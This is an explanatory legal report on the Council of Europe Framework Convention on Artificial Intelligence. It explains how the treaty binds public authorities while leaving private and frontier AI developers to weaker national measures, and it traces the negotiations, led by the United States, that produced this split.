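# Binding AI rules that cover the public sector but not private developers

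## Who an AI rule binds, and how a company can fall outside it

Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) bind anyone who builds or uses an AI system. Others bind the state, including ministries, police forces and town councils, but leave private companies to weaker measures such as voluntary promises, conditions in government contracts, or possible future laws. The main international example of this second kind is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention), which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States also have domestic rules that apply to their own departments or agencies.

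### Treaties, domestic law and EU regulations

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. International organisations such as the EU can also join treaties. A state becomes a "party" once it has accepted the treaty as binding and the treaty is in force for it. Every party must carry out the treaty in good faith.

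A company cannot become a party to a treaty of this kind. The treaty normally changes what a company does only if a state acts through its domestic law, for example by passing a statute or giving a regulator new powers. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. So if a treaty requires a statute and the parliament never passes it, only the state is in breach.

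Courts in some countries can apply treaty clauses directly, without a statute to implement them. But many articles of the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) begin "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". This wording addresses governments, so a judge would find little in it to enforce against a private firm.

An EU regulation, by contrast, applies in the member states without any national law to carry it out, according to *European Union regulations*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website. It can create both rights and obligations for individuals, and people can rely on it in national courts. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 AI documents from the EU and other international bodies. It points out that a regulation automatically binds everyone who operates on the EU market, including private companies,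 whereas most international instruments address only governments.

The EU's AI Act is a regulation that has been in force since August 2024. It directly regulates the public and private bodies that supply and use AI systems, while the Framework Convention regulates the conduct of states, as the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

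A similar division exists within a single country. A government can usually instruct its own departments by internal order, but it generally needs legislation to put a duty on a private firm. A domestic AI rule can therefore be strict and fully in force without binding private companies, if it is addressed only to civil servants.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

States join most large treaties in stages, starting with signature, though news reports often run the stages together. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the official record-keeper for several treaties, explains that signing a treaty that is subject to ratification does not yet bind the state. The signature authenticates the text and expresses willingness to continue the process. Its one legal effect in the meantime is that the state must refrain from acts that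 would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, that duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

A state, or the EU, consents to be bound by a treaty it has signed by ratifying it. In many countries, the government needs parliament's approval to ratify. A treaty binds those that have ratified it once it enters into force, and each treaty can set its own conditions for entry into force.

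The Framework Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. In mid-October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four missing ratifications had to come from member states. Even if all four had arrived the day after that count, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. It is therefore a binding type of instrument that does not yet impose duties on anyone, apart from the limited ones that follow from signing or ratifying.

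### Four routes from a rule on the state to a company

A rule that binds the state can still affect a private company in four ways. The running example is a welfare office that wants to use AI to process benefit claims.

**The company acts for a public authority.** The Framework Convention covers private actors working on a public authority's behalf. The Explanatory Report to the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) counts as a public authority any body of public law at any level, and any private person who exercises official powers. If a city hands all its housing benefit decisions to a contractor, and the contractor sorts the claims with software, that use falls under the same obligations as the city's own use would.

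Stoyanova traces this to the general law of state responsibility. That law treats conduct as the state's own when a body exercises governmental authority granted by law, or when a private entity acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The city therefore cannot shed its obligations by outsourcing the work. The limits of the category are less certain because, as Stoyanova notes, lawyers can dispute what counts as acting "on behalf of" an authority or as a public power. A contractor that decides claims is an easy case, but a firm that runs a chatbot for general questions on the office's website is harder to classify.

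**The company sells to a public authority.** Suppose the benefits office makes the decisions itself but buys a tool that scores claims for likely fraud. It can attach a procurement condition, which a supplier must meet to sell to the government. The office might insist on seeing error rates for different groups of claimants, or on a right to audit the tool. The Explanatory Report lists public procurement and contracting among the activities in which a state must comply with the Framework Convention. The treaty places this duty on the state, and the contract passes some of it on to the seller. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to bid. If it signs, the condition may cover only the product the office buys, so the company could sell another version to a private insurer without running the same checks.

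**A legislature may extend a rule for public offices to private firms.** If a benefits office must tell claimants that a program scored them, the law can require a bank to tell loan applicants the same, even if the bank has no contract or other link with the state. The Framework Convention leaves this choice to each government. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, according to Dutch Treaty Database records. That declaration commits Norway, but a Norwegian bank has the duty only if law that applies in Norway imposes it.

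**Human rights law requires states to protect people from harm by companies.** The Council of Europe notes in its Explanatory Report that states have to protect and fulfil human rights as well as respect them. Lawyers call the duty to protect people from harm by others, including companies, a positive obligation. For example, if a supermarket chain uses a hiring program that turns away applicants of one ethnic origin, the state needs laws and remedies that give those applicants real protection, even though no public authority has discriminated against them. Stoyanova argues that the Framework Convention itself imposes positive obligations to regulate private actors, including obligations to prevent harm.

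This last route has the widest reach, since it does not depend on a contract or on a government's decision to extend a particular rule. It is also the least definite, because each state may choose its own means of meeting its obligations. A person who finds the protection inadequate can bring a human rights complaint against the state, but domestic law determines whether that person can also sue the supermarket.

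A company can thus fall outside an AI rule for the public sector simply by doing no work for a public authority, selling it nothing, and operating in a country that has not extended the rule to private companies. The state still has its positive obligation, but the company's duties under it depend on what the state has enacted. Ordinary law also applies to the company. Statutes on data protection or discrimination cover many uses of AI, although their drafters were mostly not thinking about how companies train powerful models.

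### Developers, deployers and the stages of a model's life

In AI policy, a developer is an organisation that trains a model, and a deployer is one that uses it. The AI Act uses the term "provider" for an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A public authority can be both a developer and a deployer if it builds a system for its own use. More often it is only a deployer, as when a benefits office buys a scoring tool.

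The seller of the tool may not have trained the underlying model. In many AI products, one company has adapted another company's general-purpose model to a particular task. The benefits office then has a contract with the seller but not with the model's developer. The office's conditions reach the developer only if the seller can get the developer to accept the same terms, and a small software firm may have little power to do so.

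Timing matters as much as contracts do. The Council of Europe gives eight examples of activities in the life of an AI system:

1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. development, including building a model or adapting an existing one
4. testing, verification and validation
5. supply, or making the system available for use
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

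The activities can overlap or repeat, and the Explanatory Report does not present the list as complete. A public authority that buys a finished product usually becomes involved at the fifth or sixth activity. By then the developer has chosen the training data, trained the model, decided which dangerous abilities to test for, and judged the results good enough for release. The authority can refuse the tool, limit what staff do with it, or keep a person in charge of each decision, but it cannot change how the model was trained. A rule on the state's use of AI therefore takes effect after others have made the main technical decisions.

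This would matter less if governments trained the leading models themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), draws on a list of 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities one, collaborations between the two five, and other organisations two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advance and historical significance, so the figures don't cover all AI models. But companies lead by so much that a different selection would probably still show them well ahead.

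The survey also found that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The most common form of release, used for 45 models, was access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. A public authority that buys this kind of access can test how the model behaves, but it has to rely on the developer for most information about its training.

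A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it, for instance to write software or to help build the next model. The developer is then also the deployer, and there may be no public authority or sale involved. Without either, the acting-for-the-state and procurement routes do not apply. Binding rules can then cover internal deployment only if the state has extended them to companies or has passed another law to meet its duty to protect people.

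### Three tests for comparing the rules

Three questions bring out what a given set of AI rules means for a company, and a frontier developer in particular.

An AI rule may bind a state, a government department, a supplier, or any company that develops or uses AI. Its text may mention private companies many times and still place every duty on governments.

AI rules start to apply at different stages of a model's life. Some apply once an official first uses a system, and others once a company offers it for sale. A rule that applies during training or testing can affect how the developer builds the model and whether the developer may use it internally.

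*What is the sanction?* Someone needs the power to respond when a duty is breached. A regulator may be able to fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. A company that breaches a procurement condition usually risks losing the contract. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law compels it to make or keep, may suffer only some damage to its reputation. To hold states to their duties, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention requires each party to report on its measures within two years of joining and to have an independent body oversee compliance. Parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty sets no fine for a state that fails to act on private companies.

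## What the Council of Europe treaty requires of states and of companies

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention sets out what the treaty covers. Its first paragraph has one clause for public authorities and a looser one for companies. The remaining three paragraphs deal with national security, research and national defence.

The treaty defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3 covers activities in the life of such a system that have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of ...". Stoyanova notes that Article 3(1) sets no minimum for how severe the interference must be or how directly the system must cause it. But the drafters did not aim to regulate AI technology as such, and a program that adjusts office heating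 would normally fall outside Article 3.

### Public authorities and the companies that work for them

Under paragraph 1(a), each party "shall apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. A government has some freedom in how it carries out each article, but it cannot choose which chapters its own offices follow.

The clause covers public bodies at every level, but federal states have some leeway. Article 33 allows a federal government to take on the treaty's obligations only as far as its constitutional division of powers permits, provided the treaty always applies to the central government. A federal party that uses Article 33 might have no duty to make a provincial police force comply, but it would have to send the province the relevant provisions with a favourable opinion and encourage it to act. Article 34 rules out every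 other reservation, so no government can ratify the treaty without the clause on companies.

According to the Explanatory Report, the treaty covers activities that a public authority delegates to a private actor or directs it to carry out, including through public procurement. Even before the treaty, a state could not avoid its obligations by outsourcing. Stoyanova notes that the European Court of Human Rights has applied this rule since at least *Costello-Roberts v United Kingdom* in 1993. The contractor itself is accountable only under its contract and domestic law.

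The mention of procurement is harder to interpret. Suppose a tax office buys access to a general-purpose model that a company trained a year earlier for customers worldwide. The purchase is public procurement, so the state must comply with the treaty when the office chooses, buys and uses the model. But the office never instructed the company to train the model, and it would be a stretch to argue that the company trained it on the office's behalf. The more natural reading is that paragraph 1(a) covers the purchase and later use, while paragraph 1(b) covers the training. A system that a supplier builds to the office's own specification is different, because the office directed its development.

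The drafters did not spell out this distinction. In any case, the Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, according to its opening. Stoyanova still regards it as an important aid to interpretation, partly because the negotiators prepared it alongside the treaty and the states' negotiating positions remain confidential.

### The duty to address risks from other companies

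Under paragraph 1(b), each party "shall address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors, in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. That purpose, set out in Article 1, is to ensure that AI activities are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. So a party must *apply* the treaty to its public authorities but only has to *address* the risks that come from companies.

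Each government has to state how it will do this in an Article 3 declaration, which it submits when it signs or ratifies. It has two options:

- It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors.
- It can take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.

In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025), a participant in the drafting describes the first option as parties choosing to be directly obliged by the relevant provisions. That obligation falls on the party, and a company has no duty of its own until a domestic law imposes one.

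A government can amend its declaration at any time. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe passes the declarations on to the other parties, but the treaty does not require those parties' consent. The drafters expected governments that chose the second option to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolved, but this expectation appears only in the Explanatory Report. Article 3 does not stop a government from moving the other way, from the full set of obligations to the looser alternative.

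According to the same report, a party has to address a risk by adopting or maintaining legislative, administrative or other measures, and acknowledging the risk is not enough. The party does not necessarily need new legislation and may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". For instance, a government worried about biased hiring tools could draw up a code of practice and invite employers to sign it.

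Such a government would still have binding duties:

- It must have measures in place that are appropriate and that serve the treaty's purpose. A code that no employer has signed would be hard to defend.
- It must declare its approach and report to the other parties on what it has done.
- It must have an independent mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty.
- It must, as appropriate, exchange information with other parties about significant risks, including those in the private sector.
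- It may not use its choice of measures to cut back its existing human rights obligations.

All of these duties fall on the state. An employer that leaves the code does not break the treaty, and may not break any other law. Its departure matters legally only because the government may then have to show that its remaining measures are still appropriate.

Some summaries leave out paragraph 1(b). *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024), a short guide for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the treaty as applying to a private actor only if it develops or uses AI on behalf of a party's public authorities. That describes paragraph 1(a) fairly but misses the state's duty to deal with other private actors. However, that duty could make little practical difference to a company in a country that relies on voluntary codes.

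The two options also differ less than they appear to. Stoyanova finds the difference hard to define, and one reason may be that the Explanatory Report allows parties to carry out any part of the treaty through guidance, circulars, other non-binding measures, or industry agreements that support self-regulation. A government that has extended Chapters II to VI to companies might therefore meet some of those obligations without passing a statute. Under this first option, it must still address every topic in those chapters, such as remedies, documentation and risk assessment, while the second gives it more freedom to choose which of these its measures will include.

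### What Chapters II to VI contain

The table summarises the main obligations in these chapters. The right-hand column gives examples of what a government that chooses the first option might require of a private bank that uses a model to decide on loans.

| Subject | What the state must do | What the bank might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and democracy (Articles 4 and 5) | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations; seek to protect democratic institutions and public debate | Respect applicants' rights under existing law |
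| Transparency and oversight (Article 8) | Ensure adequate requirements for each context, including ways to identify AI-generated content | Record what data the model uses and explain the main factors in a decision |
| Accountability (Article 9) | Ensure accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts | Answer for wrongful refusals |
| Equality and privacy (Articles 10 and 11) | Take measures against discrimination and for the protection of personal data | Check whether the model disadvantages particular groups |
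| Reliability (Article 12) | Promote reliability and trust, as appropriate | Meet standards for accuracy and security |
| Remedies and safeguards (Articles 14 and 15) | Provide effective remedies, a way to complain and procedural safeguards | Give applicants enough information to contest a refusal |
| Risk management (Article 16) | Adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Test the model before first use and after significant changes |

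The chapters also cover human dignity, the needs of children and people with disabilities, public consultation and digital skills. If a government chooses the second option, these requirements do not apply to a bank or model developer that does no public work, except where other domestic law imposes similar ones.

Much of the wording is soft even for public authorities. States must promote reliability but need not ensure it. They must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human, and only "as appropriate for the context". Stoyanova points out that a person who never learns an AI system was involved has little chance of challenging it.

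The articles on remedies set their own thresholds. The duty to document a system applies only if the system could "significantly" affect human rights. The duty to give people enough information to challenge a decision applies only if a system made or "substantially informed" that decision. The Explanatory Report leaves each party to decide what these words mean. Stoyanova objects that the thresholds create two classes of harm, since human rights law normally requires a remedy for minor interferences too.

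A few passages in the Explanatory Report are more relevant to the concerns of people who work on powerful AI models. Transparency measures may include records of where the training data came from and how the developer trained the model, balanced against trade secrets and other interests. Testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. States could protect whistleblowers who report misconduct inside AI companies. Where a system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, human oversight should, where appropriate, include operational limits that the system cannot override. These are examples of how a party could carry out the treaty, and parties are free to use other methods.

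Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party decides which measure, if any, to adopt. So it could consider prohibiting employers from using software marketed as able to read emotions in job interviews, decide against it, and still comply with the paragraph. The drafters thought that governments should reserve bans for unacceptable risks, look first for ways to mitigate the risk, and review any ban they impose.

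The paragraph is also about *uses* of AI systems, so it does not require a government to consider whether to halt the training of a model or the development of a particular ability. A government can go further, because Article 22 lets parties grant wider protection than the treaty does.

### National security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption depends on the activity's purpose, not on who carries it out, so it can cover a private firm that writes surveillance software for an intelligence service. The state must still ensure that such activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions.

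The drafters tried to keep this exemption narrow. If a company sells the same face recognition system to an intelligence service and a chain of shopping centres, the treaty still covers the shopping centres' use. It also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake. But the treaty does not define national security, and the government that wants to rely on the exemption will usually decide whether it applies.

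National defence has a broader exclusion. Under Article 3(4), defence matters "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", with no conditions attached. The drafters borrowed the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit. Other international law still applies to military AI.

For companies that build AI, the research exemption in Article 3(3) is likely to matter more. The treaty does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that tests a new hiring model on invented job applications would normally be exempt. The exemption does not cover a trial on real applicants if some of them lose an interview as a result.

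The exemption removes research from the whole treaty, so it limits both parts of paragraph 1. Even a government that applies Chapters II to VI to every company has almost no treaty duties concerning a model at the research stage, as long as the testing is harmless. The two exceptions are Article 13, which calls on parties to enable supervised environments for developing and testing AI, and Article 25(2), which provides for the exchange of information on risks that arise in research. Ordinary domestic law, human rights law and professional standards for scientific research still apply.

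The research exemption does not necessarily continue to cover a system's development once the system is released. According to the Explanatory Report, systems that become available for use should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development". A regulator with suitable powers could thus ask, after release, how a developer chose its training data, but by then the developer has already built the model. The report's commentary on Article 13 acknowledges the general problem that some risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage".

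It is also unclear when a system becomes available for use. Marcu's guide has "public use", but the word "public" is not in the treaty. If it were, a model that thousands of a company's own employees used every day could remain a research project until the company released it. The actual wording leaves room to argue that a system is available for use once those employees have it. Neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report settles whether that is correct.

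### Reports, meetings and disputes

The Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the EU and the governments that have joined, is mainly responsible for supervising the treaty. Each party must report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done under both parts of paragraph 1. A government that relies on voluntary codes will therefore have to describe them to the other parties.

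The Conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how parties should interpret the treaty. For example, it might recommend that voluntary codes are not enough for AI systems that decide who gets a job. These recommendations are not legally binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference has no fixed schedule of meetings. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single party could block a demanding system of review if it kept objecting.

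The Council of Europe's treaty sets no fines, creates no court and gives individuals no way to complain to the Conference. Two parties in a dispute can take it to the Conference if both agree, but the Conference can only advise them. A party can leave the treaty in a little over three months. Tightening paragraph 1(b) by amendment would take much longer, because an amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it.

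The treaty leaves most day-to-day supervision to independent mechanisms within each country, which must have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Governments can create new bodies or give the task to existing ones, such as data protection authorities. Stoyanova sees two weaknesses. First, the Explanatory Report describes independence as distance from the executive and the legislature but not from companies, although companies may influence the technical standards that a supervisor relies on. Second, the treaty does not connect the oversight mechanisms to its articles on remedies. By comparison, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, Convention 108+, provides for supervisory authorities that can issue decisions on violations, impose administrative sanctions and take part in legal proceedings.

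### Whether human rights law narrows the choice

Paragraph 1(b) may give governments less freedom than the phrase "other appropriate measures" suggests. States already have positive obligations to protect people from harm by companies, and paragraph 1(b) forbids a party to limit its human rights obligations when it chooses its measures. A voluntary code would therefore be enough only if it gave people the protection that human rights law requires. If only a statute could provide that protection, the government would have to pass one, whatever it wrote in its declaration.

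Stoyanova's view that the Framework Convention itself imposes positive obligations supports the central part of this argument. She compares the Framework Convention with the European Convention on Human Rights, which also applies to companies indirectly, through duties on the state. The Explanatory Report offers some support too, since it lets parties choose their means only if the result conforms with their international obligations.

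Stoyanova is doubtful about this talk of results, however. Private activities cause harm all the time, and a court does not find a state in breach of human rights law merely because someone was harmed. The court looks at whether the state knew or ought to have known about the risk, whether state measures could have prevented or reduced it, and whether it was reasonable to expect those measures. A state that foresaw a harm and could have prevented it may still not be in breach if the necessary measures would have conflicted with other legitimate interests.

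The argument is therefore stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. In the case of the supermarket chain whose hiring program rejects applicants of one ethnic origin, governments know about the risk, the victims can be identified, and a law against discrimination is an obvious and reasonable response. A state that offered those applicants only a voluntary code would find that hard to defend.

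A state could have a positive obligation to regulate frontier developers, but a claimant would find this harder to prove. A developer's model may pass through another company's product and then to a customer before anyone is harmed, which makes it difficult to trace the harm to a missing law. The government may not know what the model can do if the developer has published little about it, and it could argue that strict controls on training would hold back useful research. Human rights law thus puts the least pressure on governments to regulate where the risks are new and hard to trace to one company.

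There was also little relevant case law when Stoyanova wrote in 2025. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on harm caused by the use of AI systems. The closest cases she found, on mass surveillance in Sweden and facial recognition in Russia, both concerned the state's own actions. The court also hears complaints only against member states of the Council of Europe, and Canada, Japan and the United States have signed the Framework Convention without being members. They have other human rights obligations, but a resident of Toronto who thinks Canada has failed to control an AI company cannot take the case to the court.

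Another difficulty is that the drafters did not intend the treaty to create new human rights obligations. The ban on limiting existing obligations preserves them but does not add to them. If a voluntary code falls short of what human rights law requires, the state was already in breach before it joined the treaty.

The treaty could still change how courts understand existing obligations. As Stoyanova explains, the Strasbourg court regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges deciding what a state should have required of an employer could look to Article 14, which calls for giving people enough information to contest a decision. The treaty's principles might gradually become part of what states owe people under human rights law, even in countries that chose the looser option for companies. But this would take years of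 litigation and would happen only on issues that claimants brought to court.

Stoyanova also argues that the treaty's duties can be abstract without being weak. She compares them with the EU's AI Act, which attaches many of its duties to "high-risk" systems. The Act lists sensitive areas such as asylum, but a system used in one of them is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. Software that only does preparatory work on asylum applications might therefore escape the high-risk duties, unless it profiles people. The Framework Convention has no risk categories, so a supplier cannot avoid its general principles by arguing that a system belongs in a lower one.

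She is right that detailed rules can create loopholes, and that the Framework Convention's general duties cover some systems that the AI Act's high-risk rules miss. But her comparison covers only the high-risk test and leaves out the practices that the Act bans outright. The treaty's articles on remedies also contain thresholds much like the ones she criticises in the Act. The larger difference is who decides what a vague duty requires. Under the Act, regulators and courts can settle the meaning of "significant risk" in a dispute with the company itself. Under the treaty, the government that owes the duty is the first and often the only interpreter, and it may decide that a voluntary code is enough.

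## Why the negotiators treated companies differently

The first drafts of the Framework Convention covered both companies and public bodies. Negotiators developed the separate clause for companies in the last year of talks, mainly because the United States would not accept binding rules for its private sector. Several drafts are public and show how the wording changed, but the reasons for the changes are harder to establish because the states' negotiating positions remain confidential.

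### How the wording changed

In 2019, the Council of Europe set up an expert committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. According to Stoyanova, the experts proposed a framework convention as one option in their feasibility study of December 2020. Such a treaty sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in how they carry them out. The experts reasoned that detailed obligations might be premature, that more states would be willing to join a framework convention, and that rigid rules could hold back innovation.

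The committee also consulted the public in 2021. Respondents already disagreed about whether to regulate the private sector directly, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the negotiations based partly on interviews. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022. Its instructions allowed for a binding treaty "of a transversal character", meaning it cuts across sectors.

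The committee's chair proposed a first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in June 2022. Parties would apply it to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The draft placed some additional duties on the public sector, which the chair justified by the greater risks of AI there. The civil liberties group Statewatch later published the leaked text. Its article, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, wrongly describes the draft as covering only systems operated by the public sector.

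The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still contained the phrase about public or private actors in January 2023. Article 25 required each party to ensure that the providers and users of AI systems took "sufficient preventive and mitigating measures" against risks and kept records. Stoyanova describes the two zero drafts as regulating private actors directly. Strictly speaking, the duties fell on states, but a state would have had to impose some of them on companies.

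In July 2023, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the phrase, along with the definitions of "provider" and "user". The new scope clause covered any AI system with "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever operated it. The same article introduced an exemption for research and development. The deletion seems to have left open whether the convention would cover companies, although Stoyanova treats it as the end of direct regulation of private actors. The new clause did not exclude companies, and some of those involved understood almost identical wording in the next draft to include them. The chair had written the clause himself, and the committee had not yet discussed it.

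By December 2023 the negotiators had three competing versions of the scope clause, which the Council of Europe published side by side:

- **Option A** kept the general wording of July and made no distinction between public and private actors.
- **Option B** applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, each party would "take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
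- **Option C** covered everyone in the scope clause but set different duties in a later chapter. Parties would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" to make public authorities comply. For private entities, they would only take steps "to address progressively risks and impacts".

The final text took its division between public and private actors from Option B and the language of addressing risks and impacts from Option C. The negotiators dropped the word "progressively", so a party cannot argue that it may phase the duty in. But they also lowered the standard for the steps on private entities. Option C required these steps to accord with "the requirements of this Convention", while the final text requires only that they conform with its object and purpose. The negotiators also added the Article 3 declaration.

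The drafting group reached this compromise in March 2024, at the very end of the talks. According to Ævarsdóttir's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the full committee had no time to debate it meaningfully. She followed the negotiations for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

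### Who wanted what

Only the EU and governments that might sign the treaty could attend the drafting group. The United States had asked for this arrangement, according to the news site Euractiv (*EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*, 2023). When Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025, it replied that they were not public. Such secrecy is normal for the organisation, whose ministers rejected a proposal in 1965 to publish preparatory papers of this kind. Accounts of who wanted what therefore rely on one leaked set of comments, press reports with unnamed sources, and Hoxtell's seven anonymous interviews.

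The American position is the best documented. Euractiv saw the text of a proposal that US negotiators presented in mid-2023. It would have applied the treaty to AI activities "by or on behalf of the Party" and let each government declare whether to extend it to companies. This is known as an opt-in model.

Hoxtell's interviewees confirm that the United States held this position from the beginning, and they explain why. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI. The Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies and set terms for their contractors under existing law, but it had much less power over other companies. American officials also saw the treaty as a chance to agree with other democracies on how governments should use AI.

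The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, instead wanted an opt-out model, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. Commission officials argued that leaving companies out would make the treaty less effective, and their model fitted the EU's AI Act, which was then nearing completion. Yet the Commission and many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about attracting signatories than about a demanding text. They could compromise because the AI Act would bind companies on the EU market whatever the treaty required.

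Hoxtell and press reports say that the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan supported the Americans. Their reasons are less clear. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which was leaked, Japan called the draft's scope "unclear and too broad" but did not mention companies. British officials sent what they called initial views, which Statewatch notes did not call for covering the private sector. This is weak evidence that Britain opposed covering it. The compilation has no comments from Canada or the United States. Euractiv also lists Israel among the supporters of the American position.

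In January 2024, a full meeting of the committee ended in stalemate, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Of the five, only the United Kingdom had a vote, as a member of the Council of Europe, so the other four's main leverage was that they could refuse to sign.

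Companies seem to have played a small part in the committee. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others sent representatives, but Hoxtell found that they said little because they expected a treaty of general principles that would place no new direct duties on them. Private sector attendance fell considerably after the draft of July 2023. Companies may still have lobbied national governments.

The outcome was closer to a mixture of the American and Commission positions, although Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model won. The United States avoided default coverage of companies, but the Commission secured the compulsory declaration. Every party must also address risks from companies, whereas the American proposal of 2023 would have let a government ignore those risks without breaching the treaty.

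### The case for separate treatment

The main argument for the split was that more countries would join. A treaty does not bind a state that stays out, so even the strictest clause on companies would have had no legal force in the United States if the American government had refused to join. A looser clause could at least commit that government to rules for its own use of AI and give it a reason to take part in later meetings.

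But an opt-out would also have let the United States join without regulating its companies. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A, but she would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions. Civil society groups similarly wrote to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself and not ask other countries to "sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish".

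The two models differ mainly in their default and in how a refusal looks. With an opt-out, a government has to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty. Both Euractiv and Hoxtell suggest that the United States wanted to avoid this embarrassment. American negotiators insisted they could sign only with an opt-in, and the Europeans had to decide whether to believe them. The membership argument is thus a good reason to allow some flexibility, but a weaker reason to make coverage of companies optional for every government.

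A related argument was that a government may be unable to keep a promise to regulate companies if its legislature refuses to act. The final clause on public authorities posed less of a problem for the Biden administration because it matched powers the administration already had. Critics could answer that governments often sign a treaty and obtain the necessary legislation before they ratify it. But Congress might never have passed such a law, and the United States could not then have ratified the treaty.

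The negotiating states also had different constitutions and legal traditions. In its draft opinion for the Assembly, Ævarsdóttir's committee accepted that these differences called for general and flexible provisions. But countries can meet the same obligation by different legal means. Two countries could both have a duty to protect job applicants from private employers, for example, and one could meet it through a new AI statute and the other through its existing discrimination law.

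Switzerland gave a more principled reason in its 2022 comments. It wanted the treaty to reflect "the different responsibilities of public and private actors" and, where appropriate, to set specific requirements for government use of AI. There is a good case for this, because a person whom the state refuses a benefit or a visa cannot get one elsewhere, whereas a customer whom one bank turns down can try another. The first zero draft already accounted for this difference by giving the public sector extra duties on top of those it shared with companies. The Swiss comment supports that approach, but it doesn't justify making the shared duties optional for companies.

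The fear of writing detailed rules too early is the least convincing reason for treating companies differently. It explains why the negotiators chose broad principles, but broad principles can cover a bank as easily as a tax office. Waiting is also risky. Hoxtell describes the familiar problem that regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects early on, and by the time they understand them, the technology may be hard to change.

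Worries about innovation had more influence on the research exemption. Civil society groups wanted duties to start at the design stage, while government officials wanted the treaty to focus on how AI is used. Hoxtell calls this dispute minor compared with the one over companies. For a frontier developer it may have been just as important, because the exemption can keep model training outside the treaty.

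### The case against it

The Parliamentary Assembly must give an opinion on every new Council of Europe treaty before the ministers adopt it. It approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, but regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally.

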